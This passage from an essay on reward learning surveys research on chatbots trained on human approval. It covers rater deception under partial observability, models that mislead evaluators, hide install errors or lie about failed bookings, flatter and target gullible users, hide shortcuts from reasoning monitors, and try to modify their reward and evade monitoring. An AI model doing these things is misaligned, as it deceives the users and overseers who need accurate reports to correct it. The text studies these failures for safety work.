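In the career example, the prior over environments included how each parent would answer, and the child could exploit that. The methods in this section treat less as unknown. AceIRL has to discover what the expert does, but it assumes that the expert's reward function is fixed before the agent acts and that a known rule connects it to the expert's behaviour. If so, moving a door can change what the agent learns but not what the supervisor wants, and the learning process is uninfluenceable. But if the moved door sends someone past a coffee machine every day, they may acquire a taste for coffee, and the agent would mistake this for a preference they had all along.

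Repeated inverse reinforcement learning also has a weakness in how it counts mistakes. Amin and colleagues say that a suboptimal policy arguably should not count as a mistake if the person doesn't realise it is suboptimal. This is reasonable for their agent, which only narrows down an ellipsoid. But an agent that planned ahead to minimise surprises could keep its mistake count just as low by hiding its errors, as the tomato-watering agent did with its bucket.

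A newer method deliberately influences the teacher's answers. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot works out which features its teacher neglected, such as the distance between a mug of coffee and a person. It concentrates its questions on those features and tells the teacher to focus on them. In simulation, concentrating the questions improved the learned reward by 13% after five questions. In a study with 12 people, concentrating the questions and instructing the teacher each helped.

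The robot accounts for its own influence by assuming that people ignore every feature it didn't name. In simulation, where the simulated people were built to do this, the instructions helped at first but later hindered learning, because the answers no longer showed how much the named feature mattered relative to the others. Real people may not follow the instructions so completely. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance all of them. If someone does consider the other features, the robot still attributes the whole choice to the one it named.

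## Language models trained on human approval

Most of the failures described so far come from thought experiments, gridworlds and simulated robots. Companies train chatbots on what people say they like, so they are a good test of which failures also occur in products. The tomato garden failure, in which an agent earned reward for plants that only looked watered, appears most clearly in chatbots. There is much less evidence that language models try to change what their supervisors want.

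### Stored comparisons and fresh feedback

In its simplest form, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, then trains the language model to score well with it. The comparisons are already recorded by then, so nothing the language model writes can change them. It can't catch a rater in a hurry or lead one towards a convenient answer.

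However, the recorded ratings also include the raters' mistakes. If raters approved confident answers without checking them, the reward model has probably learned to give confident answers high scores whether or not they are correct, and the language model can score well by sounding confident.

Repeated training on fresh feedback gives a model more ways to influence its supervisor. Suppose a company collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its chatbot every week and trains the next version on them. Users read the chatbot's replies just before they rate it, and those replies can change what they believe or do. The model also has more information about its supervisor, because a user's messages reveal a good deal about that user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually has no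 information about the paid annotator who will score it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

Training makes a chatbot's well-rated replies more likely, and over several rounds this can produce replies that sway people, even if the model never predicted that they would. The agent in the career gridworld likewise learned to avoid both parents without planning to.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

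Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF teaches when raters can't see everything in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their example, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a few characters to a command to hide any error message.

Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the rater if the log shows the error and −6 if the assistant hides it, while not trying is worth 0. The log always shows a successful installation, so if it doesn't mention one, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. A rater who thinks the two equally likely values such a log at −3, which is better than the −5 for a visible error. Training therefore favours hiding the error, although this actually leaves the rater 1 point worse off. Showing the error would score higher only if the rater were more than five-sixths sure that a log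 with no mention of the installation concealed a failure.

Making the rater more suspicious doesn't solve the problem in general. In a second example, the log normally shows errors but not successes. Suppose the installation works half the time, and is worth 5 if it works and −1 if it fails. The assistant can also print a long report that proves success, but this annoys the rater, who subtracts 1 point. The table shows each plan's actual value and how valuable it looks to two raters. When a log shows neither errors nor success, one rater thinks the chance of success is 10%, and the other thinks it is 90%.

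| Plan | True value | To a suspicious rater (10%) | To a trusting rater (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install, and report only errors | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install, and print a long report | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Don't install | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The assistant learns to print long reports if the rater is suspicious and to do nothing if the rater is trusting. No level of trust leads it to the best plan, because the rater cannot tell a silent success from not trying, and an assistant that doesn't try never produces an error message.

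Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong, at least when each state of the world always produces the same observation. They assume a noisily rational rater who guesses at whatever is out of sight, and a training method that treats the rater as having seen everything. With enough comparisons, the method learns how good each outcome *looks*. For any policy,

nominal value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

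A policy that is best by nominal value, but not by true value, has a higher nominal value and a lower true value than one that is best by true value, but not by nominal value. Nominal value minus true value is therefore larger for the first policy, so the rater must either overestimate it more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, or underestimate it less, which they call *overjustification*. Hiding errors is an example of deceptive inflation, and printing long reports is an example of overjustification. The result doesn't depend on the assistant intending to deceive anyone.

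A training method could correct for the rater's beliefs if it were given what the rater believed on seeing each log. In four tests with a simulated rater, the corrected method found the best policy three times, and the ordinary method never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the rater's comparisons weren't enough to determine the right reward function. For example, if an installation works, the log is the same whether or not the assistant was ready to hide an error, so the rater's answers can't show how they value each case. Real raters' beliefs also differ from person to person, and nobody has catalogued them.

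### Wrong answers that convince people

Raters can also miss things in plain view if they don't have time to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes this worse, using 150 hours of work by real people.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

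Wen and colleagues trained two models for the reading task. One used a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Too few human judgements existed for the programming task, so a program instead earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule stood in for the judgement of the students, who had mostly written a couple of simple tests in a pilot study.

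After training, people approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more accurate.

| Task and reward | People's judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
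| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance, even though they were making an effort. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer functions, so the students had to rely on their tests. Its faulty programs sometimes passed every test a student wrote, whereas before training they usually failed the first one.

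In a control run, Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were actually correct. Accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often, which supports the view that the flawed reward was responsible. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. In earlier work by others, it had identified deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the programming model trained with the flawed reward.

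The people in this study had no part in training the models, and the reward did not change during training. Fixing the evidence in advance therefore prevents a model from steering people while it trains, but it does not prevent the finished model from misleading people, as happened here. The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and people with more time or expertise might have caught more of the errors.

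### Training on a thumbs-up

Williams and colleagues studied the riskier arrangement, in which each version of a model trains on feedback about the previous one. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by language models, and the researchers labelled the highest-rated conversations as good and the lowest-rated ones as bad. They then made replies like the good ones more likely using KTO, a training method that needs single labelled examples rather than pairs. The training covered four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings.

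| The user | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as using drugs | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| Wants to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about an error | To say that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks so that the user would try it |
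| Asks about a political issue | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The model behaved well at first, except in some of the conversations about trying something harmful. It learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds, and the behaviour became more extreme as training continued. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters did the same.

In these first experiments, every user could be won over by harmful replies. That isn't realistic for therapy, where many people would prefer hard truths to encouragement, so Williams and colleagues made most of the therapy users give sensible feedback. The rest, whom they call *gameable*, had background stories suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate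 advice. It still did so when the stories did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

Targeting gameable users increases a model's approval. Suppose these users give a thumbs-up to 90% of harmful replies and 60% of sensible ones, while other users give it to 20% and 80%. In a thousand conversations, a model that is always sensible gets 796 thumbs-ups, and one that is always harmful gets 214. A model that is harmful only to the gameable 2% gets 802. Its lead of six in a thousand would hardly show in an average, but its approval is 30 percentage points higher in the conversations where it behaves differently. Ordinary training in gridworlds could overlook a goal that mattered in only 1% of levels, but here the model learned to target 2% of users because it could identify them from their messages.

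The researchers tried two fixes. One was to mix standard safety examples into every round, which did little in the therapy setting even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. The other was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before the original model trained on them. The researchers tried giving GPT-4o-mini a general instruction to look for harm, a written list of principles, or a five-point scale. They also tried training against vetoed conversations instead of discarding them. The vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

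In the booking conversations, the vetoes stopped the model from lying about the booking. Instead, it learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A judge, human or otherwise, would find this harder to object to. In the therapy and political conversations, the model kept producing replies that the judge could recognise as harmful, even though it had trained only on borderline replies that the judge had let through.

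Standard tests for flattery and offensive language often showed no change in the harmful models. When 2% of users were gameable, the harmful models scored the same as the original model. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did not make the therapy conversations safer. A developer would have to inspect conversations like those in training, with similarly vulnerable users, to find the problem.

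The simulated users are the study's main weakness. Williams and colleagues decided what these users would reward, and they call the smoking scenario unrealistic. They didn't test real people because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The targeting result depends least on the simulation, since it requires only that a few real users reward replies that are bad for them.

### The GPT-4o update

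In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The user ratings probably increased the flattery further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first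 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's automated tests generally showed good results, but none of the tests that could affect a release measured flattery. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users had responded well. The rollout finished on 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

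The user trial was a poor check on this kind of failure because such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, preferences between responses and how much people use the model. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on these measures. Wen and colleagues had warned a few months earlier that developers who spot-check a model can be misled, since they are human too. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the user trials look good.

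This is the best public evidence that a failure of this type has reached a widely used product, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, several things had changed at once, and the company didn't publish a comparison with the new signal removed. Its account also doesn't show that the model treated easily flattered users differently.

### Penalising an admission

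Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch cheating. Training can corrupt this evidence too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which a penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning.

To estimate the effect of such a penalty, Google analysed a small existing training run that was not part of any released model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, so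 the penalty was probably the cause.

According to a report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning. Mowshowitz adds that indirect pressure may still make such monitoring harder. A model's reasoning can also be misleading even if training never penalizes it. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers.

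Written reasoning can also mislead a supervisor that is itself an AI. Exame describes a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of rule-breaking by an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The reasoning may have made the violations sound justified, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the result or say how many records it is based on. Other studies have found cases where reading the reasoning helped a monitor.

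The opposite approach is to train models to admit their shortcuts. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin describe models that learned to exploit cues such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. Models first trained to acknowledge such cues still learned to exploit them, but almost always said so. This training doesn't stop the cheating, but it helps a supervisor see and correct it.

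### Influence or imitation

Training gives a model an incentive to influence its supervisor if a reply earns more approval because of how it changes that person. The model can respond to this incentive by repeating whatever earned approval before, without having influence as a goal. Whether training rewards influence is therefore a separate question from whether the trained model pursues it.

The four settings of Williams and colleagues differ in how far the model had to change the user to earn approval. The therapy users already wanted encouragement and the political users already held their views, so the model could earn approval by agreeing with them, without changing them. In the booking conversations, the model could earn approval by lying, which gave the user a false belief. Only the conversations about trying something harmful rewarded the model for changing what the user did, which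 then changed how the user felt and rated later replies. These conversations come closest to an agent steering its supervisor, but they are also the least realistic of the four. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, where such steering should earn more approval, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. However, training was so unstable that this result is weak evidence about better methods.

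There is a good case for imitation on the second question. KTO found the harmful replies by random sampling, and Wen and colleagues' models misled people whose reactions they had never observed. Google's model only had to learn that certain words lowered its score. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, a 2026 experiment, trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on many coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. It reports that the models learned a wide range of tricks but only a slight drive to use them instead of making an honest attempt.

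Other evidence suggests that some models do respond to whoever is judging them. The therapy chatbot, for example, adapted to each user. When Williams and colleagues gave it a private space to reason in, it often wrote that deceiving a user was for the user's own good. The researchers call this *motivated reasoning*, meaning that training had rewarded the behaviour and the model produced arguments for it afterwards. But the model had never used such a space in training, and written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer.

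Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* reports that in February 2026, during training, Anthropic noticed Claude Mythos Preview writing comments to a "reviewer", even in tasks that were not supposed to have one. The model had also learned to add many warnings and qualifications, because they raised its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training tasks. The comments could have been an attempt to please a reviewer the model believed was there, but they could equally have been a habit carried over from tasks that did have one.

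In a more deliberate test, Anthropic then trained a model on 80 tasks that had previously allowed cheating. Xataka reports that in simulations this model tried to modify its own reward function and evade monitoring, which the company's released models did not do in the same tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* adds that the model still refused ordinary harmful requests, such as help with a terrorist plot, but complied when Anthropic told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. One would expect this from a model that pursues good grades, but also from one that has learned to behave in a certain way whenever a task looks like its training, since all the tasks it had cheated on were graded.

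A sharper test would keep the grader visible to the model but change what it rewards. A model that pursues approval should change its behaviour as soon as it understands the new rule, while one that cheats out of habit should continue until further training corrects it. Even then, it would be hard to tell why the first model pursues approval. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* argues that researchers can't yet tell whether a real model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

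The answer affects which fixes will last. If a model is repeating a habit, removing the bad examples from its training should mostly fix the behavior, but if it is working out what its supervisor will accept, it may find a way around each new rule. The booking assistant's switch from lying to discouragement looks like the second case, but it happened over several rounds of retraining, so trial and error could also have produced it.
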